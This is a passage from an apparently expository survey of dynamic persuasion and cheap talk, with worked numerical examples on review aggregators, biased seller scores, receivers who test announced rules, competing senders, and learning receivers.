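In Luo and Wolitzky's model, receivers see every past message but never learn whether those messages were true, which makes it harder to hold a sender to its word. Receivers are generally safer the more they know about the past if the sender has committed to a rule. Without such a commitment, a platform that publishes less than the full record can make trade more efficient, and the platform also decides how to divide the benefit between the two sides. In both cases, much depends on whether the receivers interpret the record correctly.

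### A committed sender prefers receivers who know nothing

The record makes no difference to an online seller that has committed to a rule, because buyers already know the rule and can't infer the present item's quality from that of past items. History matters when the present state depends on earlier events, as in *Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs* (Iyer, Xu and Zu, 2023). In that model, a committed sender advises one short-lived receiver after another, and each receiver's action affects the next state. Each receiver forms her prior from what she knows about earlier states and actions. She may know all of them, none of them, or only those from before a certain date. For instance, a driver may remember how busy a district was when she dropped off a passenger there earlier.

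Iyer and colleagues prove that the sender's average payoff is lowest when receivers know the full history and highest when they know none of it. When receivers learn about past events after a delay, lengthening the delay never lowers the payoff and can raise it.

The persuasiveness constraint is stricter when a receiver knows the history, because obeying must then be her best choice given that particular history. If she doesn't know it, obeying only has to be best on average over the histories that might have occurred. Any rule that persuades informed receivers therefore also persuades uninformed ones, but advice that is worth following on average may not be worth following after a particular history.

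In an example from the paper, the state is either good or bad. Each receiver wants to accept when it is good and refuse when it is bad, while the sender always wants her to accept. After an acceptance, the state changes with probability 80%. After a refusal, it stays the same with probability 80%. (The paper misprints one of these probabilities, but the values given here reproduce its results.)

If receivers know nothing about the past, the sender can advise all of them to accept. The state is then good half of the time, so each receiver believes it is good with probability 1/2 and follows the advice. The sender earns 1 per period, the most it can get.

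A receiver who knows the last state and action starts with a belief of either 0.8 or 0.2. At 0.8 she accepts without further information. At 0.2 the sender can persuade her at most 40% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the online seller. The higher belief arises only after somebody has accepted in a bad state, which happens in 20% of periods. The sender therefore averages

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52

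In this example, receivers who know the history make the right choice 80% of the time, compared with 50% for those who know nothing. The whole improvement comes from the history, because the sender's advice still leaves receivers no better off than if they had acted on their priors.

Even a short delay in receivers' information helps the sender a great deal. Iyer and colleagues calculate that when receivers know everything except the most recent state and action, the sender can earn 0.58 with messages that depend only on the present state, and 0.81 if they can also depend on the last four periods.

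With longer delays, receivers' information barely changes their beliefs about the current state. If everybody accepts, a receiver whose information is ten periods out of date puts the probability that the state is good between 0.498 and 0.502. She would refuse at 0.498, so the sender has to leave a small margin, for example by occasionally advising a receiver to refuse when the state is bad. Iyer and colleagues show that when the delay is long, the sender can use a rule of this kind that doesn't depend on the past and still earn almost as much as if receivers had no history.

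Full history and no history give the same result if history never moves receivers' priors too far. Suppose the sender's best rule for uninformed receivers produces posteriors of 0 and 1/2, as the online seller's does. If informed receivers always start between these two values, the sender can still bring them to the same posteriors equally often. For example, if half of them start at 1/6 and half at 1/2, the sender persuades a third of the first group and all of the second, or 2/3 overall, the same as when uninformed receivers all start at 1/3. Iyer and colleagues prove that this holds generally if every prior that history can produce is a weighted average of the posteriors the sender wants, and those posteriors meet a technical condition. The first condition fails in the example with payoffs of 1 and 0.52, because the only posterior the sender wants is 1/2 and informed receivers start at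 0.8 or 0.2.

### A rating that hides the date of the next test

A seller that cannot commit needs some kind of record to be believed, but with a full one and reviews that are correct 90% of the time, it averages at most about 0.30 sales per period. Best and Quigley show that a platform can raise the seller's payoff almost to the commitment payoff of 2/3 by telling buyers less. They call their scheme a review aggregator. It works in four steps:

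1. The platform gives the seller a good rating and shows it to the next T buyers. They see nothing else about the past, and they don't know how many buyers have come since the last test.
2. Each buyer hears the seller's message, decides and, if she buys, leaves a review. The seller knows when the next test is due but does not see the reviews.
3. After T buyers, the platform counts the bad reviews. If there are fewer than some limit X, the seller passes and a new good phase begins.
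4. If the seller fails, its rating is bad for a fixed number of periods, Z. Buyers ignore everything it says during this time, and then a new good phase begins.

Suppose T and Z are both 10,000, the limit is 3,200, and reviews are correct 90% of the time. A seller that says "good" for all its good items and 45% of its bad ones can expect about 3,030 bad reviews per phase, roughly 330 of them mistaken. The actual number typically differs by about 46, so the seller fails fewer than one test in a thousand and almost never goes through a bad phase. It makes 0.63 sales per period.

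The seller could instead lie about every item, sell all 10,000 and then sell nothing for 10,000 periods. It would average only half a sale per period, so a patient seller prefers to pass. To pass regularly, it must keep its lying rate below about 48%. A buyer who hears "good" from a seller with a good rating is therefore slightly more than 50% sure that the item is good, and she buys.

The scheme depends on buyers not knowing where they are in the phase. A seller that has been more honest than necessary with the first 9,900 buyers can safely lie to all of the last 100. Those last buyers would refuse to buy if they knew their position. But a buyer who sees only the rating may be anywhere in the phase, so she judges the seller by its average behaviour, which is barely changed by occasional stretches in which the seller always lies.

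With a full record, buyers would recognise these stretches, so the test would no longer work. Best and Quigley note that delaying the release of reviews is not enough in general, because buyers must also be unsure of their position. Varying the length of the phases at random is one way to keep them unsure.

The platform itself has to follow the procedure. Best and Quigley consider this easier than having the seller commit to a signalling rule, because the platform never learns an item's quality before the sale and controls only how it publishes reviews. It could also release the full record of each good phase after it ends, so anyone could check whether the platform had applied the test correctly.

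### Who gains from the coarse rating?

The same scheme can support honest advice. An honest seller receives about 330 bad reviews per 10,000 buyers, all of them mistaken. If the limit is 400 bad reviews, the seller can lie about only 1% of its bad items. The bad phase must last more than twice as long as the good one. Otherwise, because honesty earns only 1/3 per period, the seller would do better to lie about everything and accept the penalty.

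The following figures assume reviews that are correct 90% of the time and a seller that uses its whole allowance of lies.

| What buyers see | Share of bad items called good | Seller's average payoff | Buyers' average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record, honest equilibrium | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rating with a limit of 400 bad reviews | 1% | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Rating with a limit of 1,800 | 24% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
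| Rating with a limit of 3,200 | 48% | 0.65 | 0.01 |

A strict rating is better for both buyers and the seller than the full record, because it avoids most of the periods when buyers would stop believing the seller after mistaken reviews. A lenient rating gives almost the whole benefit to the seller. Best and Quigley conclude in the published version of their article that coarse summaries can support any pattern of communication the sender prefers to one-shot cheap talk, without losses from punishment. These patterns include honest advice and also the rule that leaves buyers with no benefit.

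The platform's interests determine which limit it chooses. Best and Quigley consider a platform that takes a fixed share of sellers' surplus. It wants sellers to earn a lot from each transaction, but it also needs buyers, who come only if they benefit. Suppose each side's participation rises by 0.5% when its own surplus per transaction rises by 1%, and by 0.5% when the number of participants on the other side rises by 1%. Their formula then implies that the platform gives sellers five times as much surplus as it gives buyers. This corresponds to a lying rate of 1/3, which leaves buyers with about 0.11 per period.

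Whether buyers gain from such a platform depends on how accurate reviews are. In the honest equilibrium with a full record, buyers get more than the 0.11 they get with the platform if reviews are correct more than 60% of the time. If reviews are less accurate, mistaken punishments prevent so much trade that buyers are better off with the platform's rating, even though it lets the seller lie. Best and Quigley find that sellers gain from the platform in either case. The comparison favours the full record, however, because it assumes that buyers and the seller settle on the honest equilibrium rather than a trust cycle in which lies take the buyers' surplus.

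### Scores that miss undetected lies

The reviewers in Best and Quigley's model make mistakes in both directions, but on many platforms errors mostly favour the seller. Everyone can see when the seller admits to a defect, but a lie goes on record only if somebody notices and reports it. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) studies a seller of refurbished phones whose public score has this flaw.

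The score r lies between 0 and 1, and buyers read it as the share of bad items that the seller admits are bad. The platform moves the score a fraction ρ of the way towards 1 when the seller admits that an item is bad, and the same fraction of the way towards 0 when somebody detects a lie. Good items and undetected lies leave the score unchanged.

Suppose the seller lies about a fraction u of its bad items and each lie has a probability γ of being detected. For each bad item, the score rises by ρ(1 − r) with probability 1 − u and falls by ρr with probability γu. It comes to rest where the expected rise equals the expected fall:

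(1 − u)(1 − r) = γu × r, which gives r = (1 − u) / (1 − u + γu)

With u = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the score is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, although the seller is honest about only half of its bad items. The prior doesn't appear in the formula, so a seller with many good items ends up with the same score, but its score moves more slowly.

The score equals the seller's true rate of honesty only if detection is perfect or the seller always lies or never lies. The two differ most when the seller lies at a rate of 1/(1 + √γ). With γ = 0.2, that rate is about 69%, which gives a score of 0.69 and a true rate of honesty of 0.31.

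In the online seller example, a buyer who takes the score at face value will purchase as long as it is at least 1/2, because she thinks the seller lies about at most half of its bad items. With a detection probability of 0.2, the seller can keep its score at 1/2 while misrepresenting 83% of its bad items. It then makes 0.89 sales per period, above the commitment payoff of 2/3, and buyers lose 0.22 per period on average. The usual ceiling on the seller's payoff does not apply because these buyers do not update correctly.

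A buyer who knows γ can undo the error by solving the formula for the lying rate:

u = (1 − r) / (1 − (1 − γ)r)

For a score of 0.83 and γ = 0.2, this gives the true value of 0.5.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin compare the two kinds of buyers when buyers differ in how much risk they will accept. In their benchmark case, the share of buyers who purchase after hearing "good" equals the probability they assign to the item's being good. If buyers correct for missed lies, their beliefs average to the prior, so the seller's sales equal the prior whatever it does. With a prior of 0.3, that is 0.30 sales per period. If buyers take the score at face value and γ is also 0.3, the seller's best policy yields 0.4225 sales per period, 41% more. Under that policy, the seller lies about half of its bad items and has a score of 0.77.

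The formulas in the paper give the following values for other detection rates.

| Probability that a lie is detected | Score at the seller's best policy | Share of bad items called good | Sales if buyers take the score at face value | Sales if buyers correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 63% | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 50% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 37% | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Better detection makes the seller more honest but lowers its score. A buyer comparing sellers on two platforms could choose the less honest seller because its score is higher.

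More generally, Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that when the score adjusts slowly and buyers correct for missed lies, a seller gains nothing from managing its score. Either always telling the truth or always lying is at least as good as anything in between. Which is better depends on how the benefit of buying a good item compares with the loss from buying a bad one.

This result depends on the assumption about how buyers' tolerance for risk varies. If all buyers had the sharp threshold of 1/2 from the online seller example and inferred the lying rate from a slow-moving score, the seller could lie about half of its bad items and sell an average of 2/3 of an item per period. Correcting the score would spare these buyers the losses from taking it at face value, but would give them no surplus.

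### When does it pay to build trust and then spend it?

Arcaklioglu and Eksin find that when the score adjusts slowly, a seller gains no advantage by raising its score through a period of honesty and then exploiting it. The seller gives up some sales to raise the score slightly, and regains them by letting it fall back. Over a full cycle, it therefore earns a weighted average of what it would make by holding its score at each level along the way.

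In the benchmark case with γ = 0.3, a seller who holds the score at 0.6 earns about 0.405, and one who holds it at 0.9 earns 0.397. The best level to hold is 0.77, which earns 0.4225. A seller whose score swings between 0.6 and 0.9 must earn less than 0.4225. At higher adjustment speeds, a policy could earn more than 0.4225, but the gain is at most proportional to the speed.

Cycling between honesty and lying benefits the seller in some of the paper's simulations. If each switch has a fixed cost, the seller should switch less often, just as a shop that pays a fixed charge per delivery places fewer, larger orders. Cycles also help when demand is seasonal, since the seller can build trust while there are few buyers and exploit it when there are many. Arcaklioglu and Eksin contrast their result with earlier work in which cycles of trust and exploitation arise when fully rational buyers see only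 a limited record. In their own model, buyers respond mechanically to the score without considering whether the seller is about to exploit it.

### Receivers who test the announced rule

Receivers may also use the record to check whether the sender's messages mean anything. In *Persuasion in the Long Run* (Ko 2025), the sender commits to a rule and announces it, but receivers suspect that the messages may be pure noise. They compare the announced rule with an alternative that sends each message just as often but without regard to the state. They begin by trusting the announcement and abandon it if the alternative explains the record better by more than a factor α.

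In Ko's main example, each of a seller's items is good with probability 0.3. Under the best rule the seller can commit to, 60% of items get the message "good", and half of those are good. If the messages were noise, 30% of the items bought would be good. Each good purchase therefore multiplies the odds of noise against the rule by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and each bad one multiplies them by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4.

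Over many purchases, the evidence would favour the announced rule, which is the true one, but buyers may stop trusting it before then. If α is 1.39, a bad first purchase is enough, and the first item sold is bad half the time. Once buyers lose trust they stop buying, so they learn nothing more about quality. They still see the messages, but these are equally frequent under both explanations, so buyers never regain trust. In Ko's simulations, only about 32% of sequences still have trusting buyers after 200 periods. Expected sales by then are about 0.19 per period.

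A seller that commits to telling the truth never faces this problem, because every item it calls good is good. It makes 0.3 sales per period indefinitely, so a patient seller prefers honesty if buyers are this suspicious. In the simulations, the best one-period rule outperforms full honesty again once α passes a threshold somewhere between 1.6 and 1.7. The seller can also compromise by using a special message for some of its good items and never for bad ones. Each purchase after that message multiplies the evidence for noise by 0.3, which offsets several bad purchases.

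The buyers' suspicion is wrong, but they lose nothing by it under the best committed rule, because that rule gives them no surplus. If their suspicion leads the seller to choose honesty instead, the buyers gain 0.3 per period.

This protection depends on which action the sender wants. In another of Ko's examples, a traffic authority wants drivers not to speed. The probability that the police are checking is 0.3, and drivers slow down if they think it is at least 1/2. The authority's rule is to put up a warning sign whenever the police are checking and 3/7 of the time when they are not. Drivers who see the sign slow down and never find out whether the police were there. Drivers who see no sign speed and are never caught, because the police are never checking when there is no sign. Drivers therefore never see evidence against the rule, so it keeps working no matter how suspicious they are.

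Ko proves that this holds whenever the sender's preferred action reveals nothing about the state. If every action reveals the state, receivers may lose trust for a while, but they keep collecting evidence and eventually return to the announced rule. The best one-period rule is then also the best choice for a sufficiently patient sender.

### What if there is no record at all?

Removing the record has opposite effects on committed and uncommitted senders. The table gives the sender's average payoff in the examples so far. The two cases without commitment assume accurate feedback.

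| Sender | No record | Delayed or coarse record | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed online seller | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Committed sender in Iyer and colleagues' example | 1 | at least 0.81 with a one-period delay | 0.52 |
| Uncommitted online seller | 0 | up to almost 0.67 | at most 0.33 |
| Uncommitted think tank | 1 | up to almost 1.67 | at most 1.5 |

A committed sender does not need a record to be believed. When the state depends on the past, a record gives receivers knowledge that makes them harder to persuade. The sender also benefits from having no record if receivers are like Ko's, because they would have nothing to test its rule against. Without a record, the seller in Ko's example could make 0.6 sales per period indefinitely.

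Without commitment or a record, nothing the sender says today can affect what later receivers believe, so each meeting is a separate round of cheap talk. The online seller then sells nothing, and buyers also lose the surplus of up to 1/3 per period they could get from an honest seller with a record to protect.

Without a record, doubt about the seller's type does not help the seller much either. Suppose buyers think the seller may be the commitment type that lies about 45% of its bad items. A strategic seller with no record has no reputation to maintain, so it will lie about every bad item if buyers believe its claims. They believe them only if they expect an overall lying rate of at most 50%, which requires them to be at least 91% sure that the seller is the commitment type. Above 91%, the strategic seller sells every item. A 1% chance gains the seller nothing, although with a public record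 it is enough for a very patient seller to secure about 0.63 sales per period.

A buyer with no record may not know which kind of seller she faces. If the seller has committed to the rule that is best for it, following its advice gives her an average surplus of zero. If it calls everything good, she loses 1/3 on average by believing it. Refusing to buy always gives her zero, so she has reason to listen only if something other than the record, such as an audit or a legal duty to disclose, makes the seller more honest than its own interests require.

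## Can a receiver who reasons correctly still be harmed?

A buyer who reasons correctly cannot expect to do worse with any sender's messages than without them, provided she starts from the correct prior, knows how the messages depend on the state and is free to ignore them.

To prove this, let a₀ be the action she would choose on her prior alone, and a_m the action she chooses after message m. Once she has heard m, a_m is her best action, so it is worth at least as much to her as a₀:

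E[u(a_m) | m] ≥ E[u(a₀) | m]

If we multiply both sides by the probability of m and sum over all messages, the left side becomes her expected payoff when she listens. The right side becomes her expected payoff from always taking a₀, which is what she would get if the sender said nothing. The argument doesn't depend on the sender's motives, patience or commitment.

Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits L. J. Savage and I. J. Good with the result that free information never has negative expected value for someone who updates on what she learns. Philosophers dispute how far this result extends. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion clearly false, and Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that looking first is rational only as a way to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. *Can free evidence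 be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, such as a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The online buyer avoids these difficulties because she has a precise belief and buys or refuses depending on what she hears.

The theorem requires the information to be free. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, argues that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. Suppose the effort of reading the seller's description lowers the buyer's payoff by 0.1. The best committed rule gives her no surplus, so she won't read the description. To get her to read it, the seller has to leave her a surplus of at least 0.1, which limits its lying rate to 35% and its sales to 0.57 per period. At that limit, her surplus after deducting the effort is still zero. Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, studies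 a version in which the receiver chooses how much effort to make, and finds that in applications the sender does best by censoring favourable states.

A buyer can also have correct beliefs and still not know which type of seller she faces. Take the seller with a reputation of 0.8, where the commitment type misreports 25% of its bad items and the strategic type misreports all of them. A buyer who follows the advice gains 1/6 on average with the commitment type and loses 1/3 on average with the strategic type. Her expected surplus is 0.8 × 1/6 − 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.07, so she is right to buy. But if the seller is strategic, every buyer who meets it at that reputation loses 1/3 on average.

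### Gaining nothing

If the seller commits to the rule that is best for it, the online buyers get no surplus. By the proof's standard this does not harm them, because without the seller's messages they would buy nothing and also get zero. Their only loss is the surplus an honest seller would have given them.

The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is in the same position. Her payoff is 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. Without an investigation, she would acquit everybody and be right 70% of the time. With the prosecutor's investigation, she correctly convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty, correctly acquits 40%, and wrongly convicts the other 30%. She is still right 70% of the time, but her mistakes are now wrongful convictions instead of wrongful acquittals. Anyone who thinks a wrongful conviction is worse would say that the investigation did harm, but the judge's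 payoff is 0 for either mistake.

The protection also holds for receivers who give the sender's evidence too little weight, as people often do with advice from algorithms. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) studies such receivers, whose beliefs move only a fraction α of the way from the prior to the correct posterior. If a receiver switches from a₀ to another action, that action must look at least as good as a₀ at her partly updated belief. At her prior, it looked no better than a₀. Expected payoffs change linearly with belief, so the new action is also at least as good as a₀ at the correct posterior, which lies further in the same direction.

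Caution can even benefit an online buyer. With α = 1/2, her belief reaches 1/2 only after a message that should raise it to 2/3. A committed seller that knows this can lie about only a quarter of its bad items, and her surplus rises from zero to 1/6. At α = 1/4, the seller has to be completely honest to persuade her. Below 1/4, nothing it says will make her buy, and her surplus is zero again.

The seller does not need to know α in advance. Like Wu and colleagues' OP4, Pan and colleagues' algorithm errs on the side of honesty. It starts with a rule more honest than necessary and relaxes it in small steps. Over T rounds, the seller's total regret then grows only like log log T, the slowest growth any method can guarantee.

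Receivers can gain or lose when the sender learns about their bias. In three-action examples from the paper, a receiver with α = 0.2 gets 1/3 from a sender that knows her bias and nothing from one that takes her for a perfect Bayesian. With α = 1/3, she gets 0.25 from the sender that knows her bias and 0.30 from the one that doesn't.

### Misplaced trust

Overweighting the evidence is more dangerous. Consider a buyer who takes every "good" at face value, and a seller who says "good" about everything. She buys every item, gains 1 on a third of them and loses 1 on the rest:

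1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3

A naive buyer who never heard the seller would have declined to buy and received a payoff of zero. Her naivety doesn't harm her as long as the seller lies about at most half of its bad items, but a seller that knows she is naive has no reason to stay within that limit.

*Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) analyzes how a sender exploits trust in a social network, where people often treat messages as truthful because correct inference would be too hard. The sender exaggerates its opinion to such an audience, up to the most extreme message available. If the audience is Bayesian, a sender with the same motive reports only which of several ranges its opinion falls in, much as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

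A milder misreading can transfer value in the same way. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) studies a receiver who links a recommendation more closely to the state it favours than he should, which makes him easier to persuade. In the main case, total welfare is the same as with a rational receiver, so any gain to the sender comes at the receiver's expense.

A receiver can also understand the announced rule but be wrong about whether the sender follows it. In an example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank's report on the economy is right three times out of four, and a firm makes a large investment if the report is good. If a political leader can rewrite the report a third of the time and always makes it good, the firm should put the probability that the economy is good at 5/8 after a good report, which is too low for a large investment. A firm that believed the report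 always followed the announced rule would put it at 3/4 and invest too much.

Finally, the receiver's prior may be wrong. Suppose buyers think 40% of the items are good, when only a third are. Without messages they would decline, so the error would do no harm. But a committed seller can now lie about two thirds of its bad items and still raise buyers' belief in the items it calls good to 1/2. It sells 0.78 items per period and buyers lose 0.11. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, examine a related disagreement between a politician and a bureaucrat. If the two share a prior, no policy experiment can raise the bureaucrat's average effort, so the politician can gain from persuasion only if their priors differ.

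### Costs to the next receiver

A receiver who makes none of these mistakes can still be harmed by what the sender tells other people. In the two-period example, the sender gives up 0.1 to make receiver 1 accept, because this raises receiver 2's prior from 1/3 to 0.6. Suppose that anyone who decides in this new situation also loses 0.5 whatever she does, perhaps because she is in a crowded district where every driver has to wait.

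Receiver 2 cannot avoid the cost, so it doesn't affect her decision. She accepts, which is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to her, and ends up with −0.3. If receiver 1 had refused, receiver 2 would have averaged zero, because the sender's best rule leaves her no surplus. The sender's plan makes receiver 1 accept with probability 2/3, so receiver 2's expected payoff is

2/3 × (0.2 − 0.5) + 1/3 × 0 = −0.2

With a silent sender in period 1 it would have been zero.

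| What the sender does in period 1 | Receiver 1's expected payoff | Receiver 2's expected payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tells the truth | 0.33 | −0.10 | 0.23 |
| Calls half of the bad items good | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Both receivers understand the rule, and each chooses what is best for themselves. Receiver 2 is harmed because receiver 1 has no reason to consider her. Honest advice also harms her, but less, and receiver 1 then gains more than she loses.

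If a single receiver stayed for both periods and weighted them equally, she would take the later loss of 0.3 into account when deciding whether to accept, and would accept only if her belief were at least 0.65. If the second-period advice stayed the same, the sender could lie about at most 27% of the bad items in period 1, and the receiver would be no worse off over the two periods than if the sender had stayed silent.

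### Costs to a principal

Many receivers act for someone else, whom economists call the principal. If the receiver's payoff leaves out something the principal cares about, the proof rules out harm to the receiver but not to the principal.

Suppose the online buyer is an employee who purchases parts for a firm. She counts the gain or loss on each part but ignores the firm's storage cost of 0.4 per part. With an honest seller, the firm gains 1/3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.2 per period. Under the seller's best committed rule, the employee breaks even on the parts, but the firm pays for storage in two periods out of three, so it loses 0.27 per period on average. If storage cost more than 1 per part, even honest advice would hurt the firm.

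The firm can restore the protection by charging storage to the employee's budget. She will then buy only if her belief is at least 0.7, so the seller has to cut its lying rate to 21%, and the firm breaks even.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) gives a starker case, in which the agent's favourite outcome is the one the principal most dislikes. The principal's expected payoff is about 0.71 if the agent knows nothing and zero if he learns the state. In that model the principal controls the information and can withhold it, but a firm can't do that when its employee hears from an outside seller.

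Limiting what the receiver can do may help the receiver. Su, Kempe and Subramanian (2021), in *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals*, consider a sender who always wants the same action but likes it better when it suits the state. The seller, for instance, might prefer to sell good parts because customers return fewer of them. If the firm lets the employee buy in at most half of all periods, the seller recommends every good part and uses the remaining sixth of periods to recommend bad ones. The average gain on parts is then 1/6 per period, before storage, instead of zero. If the limit is a third, the seller recommends only good parts. Su and colleagues prove that with two states, under mild conditions, a more constrained receiver never does worse than a less constrained one. With more states, a more constrained receiver can do worse.

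### Does a rival sender help?

Free speech and adversarial trials rest partly on the idea that competing senders reveal more than a single sender would. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that whether they do depends on what each sender can reveal.

In one of their examples, two firms each make a drug that works for a given patient with probability 20%. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy it only if its chance of working is above 50%. Each firm either fully discloses how well its own drug works for each patient or discloses nothing. The table gives the shares of patients who buy from firm 1 and firm 2, in that order.

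| | Firm 2 says nothing | Firm 2 discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 says nothing | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| Firm 1 discloses | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

Both firms would be better off if both disclosed, since they would then also sell to the demanding patients. But whatever its rival does, each firm sells more by saying nothing, because a firm that discloses usually loses the less demanding patients to its rival. So neither firm discloses, and patients learn less than they would if the two firms colluded.

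If each firm could also test its rival's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica call a setting Blackwell-connected if each sender, whatever the others reveal, can alone add enough information to produce any feasible outcome that is more informative. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that, whatever the senders' preferences, collusion would not reveal more than competition. If collusion did reveal more in such a setting, at least one sender would prefer the collusive outcome to the competitive one and could produce it alone, so the competitive outcome would not be an equilibrium.

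The condition fails whenever a firm can provide information only about itself, or when each sender has a limited supply of evidence. In another example from the paper, one food firm uses genetically modified ingredients and wants to prove them safe, while its rival wants the public to stay unsure. If each can run only a limited study, the public gets one study if the firms compete and two if they collude. The theorem also assumes that the senders move at the same time, that information costs them nothing and that receivers can process all of it.

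### Why patient rivals fall silent

A long horizon can make competition even less informative. *Dynamic Competitive Persuasion* (Whitmeyer, 2018) studies two long-lived senders who each provide information to one short-lived receiver per period. When the senders don't set prices, the game has a single equilibrium, in which more patient senders reveal less. As their patience approaches its limit, they reveal nothing, at least if receivers rate them equally at the start.

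For example, suppose two sellers have products of fixed quality, each good with probability 1/3, and later buyers know everything that either seller has revealed. If both reveal nothing, they share the buyers equally. One of them could run a test that has a 1% overall chance of exposing its product as bad. If the product passes, it looks slightly better than its rival's and wins today's buyer, so running the test raises the seller's chance of winning that buyer from 50% to 99%. A seller that cared only about today would run the test.

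The lead is temporary, because the rival can run a similar test in the next period and move ahead, but the damage from failing is permanent. With a discount factor of 0.999, a 1% risk of losing half of all future buyers is an expected loss of about five sales, while the test gains the seller about half a sale today. The seller would therefore accept only a much smaller risk, which means a much less informative test. The acceptable risk shrinks to zero as the seller becomes more patient.

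This silence hurts buyers, who get a good product a third of the time, compared with five times in nine if both sellers told the truth. Buyers are short-lived, so they can't encourage disclosure by rewarding the seller that told them more. If buyers rate one seller higher at the start, that seller stays silent, but the other must reveal something to have a chance of catching up.

Letting the sellers set prices does not solve the problem. Whitmeyer shows that sellers who are patient enough can then sustain almost any feasible payoffs that give each seller at least what it could secure alone.

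### When rivals do reveal more

Receivers seem to fare better when senders compete for their business in a one-shot game. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that senders reveal more about their own proposals as the number of senders grows, and reveal everything in the limit. In *Attraction versus Persuasion* (Au and Whitmeyer, 2018), customers must make an effort to visit sellers, and sellers disclose fully if expected quality is high enough or competition is fierce enough. Sellers benefit from being informative in this model because advertising an informative visit attracts more customers.

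Two rival senders can be enough to protect a receiver who listens to only one of them. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), several senders commit to signalling rules, and the receiver compares them and chooses one sender to hear. If each sender thinks there is even a small chance that its rivals share the receiver's interests, the receiver learns everything he needs in every equilibrium. If he learned less, a rival could copy the chosen sender's rule but reveal more in the cases where its own interests agree with the receiver's. Both the rival and the receiver would prefer the new rule, so the receiver would switch to the rival.

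Hearing both senders can be worse for the receiver than hearing one. In the paper's example, a policymaker has two experts who nearly always want a policy implemented, whether or not it is beneficial. If he hears both, there is an equilibrium in which biased experts always recommend the policy and he nearly always follows, whereas if he hears only one, he always makes the right decision. Hearing only one no longer protects him if the experts are certain to be biased, because neither then gains by being more truthful.

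### Evidence and independent information

Receivers don't need to trust a sender that cannot fake its evidence. Suppose good items come with a certificate that bad items never have. The online seller shows the certificate whenever there is one, so buyers infer that an item without one is bad. They get the full surplus of 1/3 per period even if the seller has no reputation. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 1986 result by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts extending this to several senders with verifiable messages. If in every state at least one sender wants the receiver to know that state, the receiver learns everything in the only equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica also cite Marco Battaglini's finding that full revelation is usually possible with two experts whose messages can't be verified, when the uncertainty has several dimensions.

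Disclosure costs weaken this protection. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that when disclosing evidence is costly, each sender may disclose less if others disclose more. An extra sender, or better outside information, can then leave the receiver worse off. The paper finds no such harm when concealing or falsifying evidence is costly instead, because more disclosure by one sender then encourages more by the others.

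A receiver can also gather information herself. Suppose the online buyer has her own free test that is right 80% of the time. If she acted on the test alone, she would buy after a positive result and earn 0.13 per period. A committed seller adapts its rule to the test. If the seller sees her result, it sells 0.53 items per period instead of 0.67, and if it doesn't, it can sell at most 0.47. Her surplus is 0.13 in both cases, all of it from her own test.

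When the sender cannot commit, what the receiver learns beforehand can change which equilibria are possible. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (Whitmeyer, 2020) compares the receiver's best equilibria with and without such information, assuming the sender also knows what she has learned. If messages matter to her only for what they reveal, the information never hurts her when there are two states, or when the game is cheap talk and she has two actions. With three states and three actions, it can hurt her even in cheap talk, because the sender may tell her much less at her new belief.

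## What if the receivers learn from experience instead of computing beliefs?

To apply Bayes' rule, a buyer needs to know the prior and the seller's lying rate. Few real buyers know either, but they could learn from what happened to earlier buyers. Suppose everyone who visits the online seller uses the same shopping app. After each visit, the app records what the seller said and whether the item was good. It uses this record to decide for the next buyer, so learning accumulates even though each buyer leaves after one decision.

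The sequence of buyers then amounts to a single learner that has a long memory but doesn't plan ahead. It uses the record to choose what seems best for the present buyer, and never turns down a good purchase to make the seller behave better later. Successive uses of one AI model have the same structure if its developer keeps updating it on the results.

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, study a sender who faces such a learner for T periods. Each period goes as follows:

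1. The learner uses the past to fix its response to every message the sender might send.
2. The sender, who may know these responses, chooses a signalling rule for this period only.
3. The sender observes the state and sends a message, and the learner responds.
4. Both collect their payoffs, and the learner gets feedback on how its action turned out.

Announcing a rule has no effect on a learner that looks only at the record. Lin and Chen conclude that in this setting Bayesian persuasion and cheap talk are the same problem.

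### Regret and swap regret

A learning receiver's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best fixed response to each message from the start. For example, suppose the seller called ten items "good" and seven of them were. Buying all ten would have earned 7 − 3 = 4. If the app bought only six, four good and two bad, it earned 2, so its regret is 2.

Swap regret allows a more detailed comparison. It asks how much the learner would have gained by going through its past choices and replacing each action, wherever it occurred, with some other action. Write m_t for the message in period t, ω_t for the state, a_t for the learner's action and u for its payoff. Then

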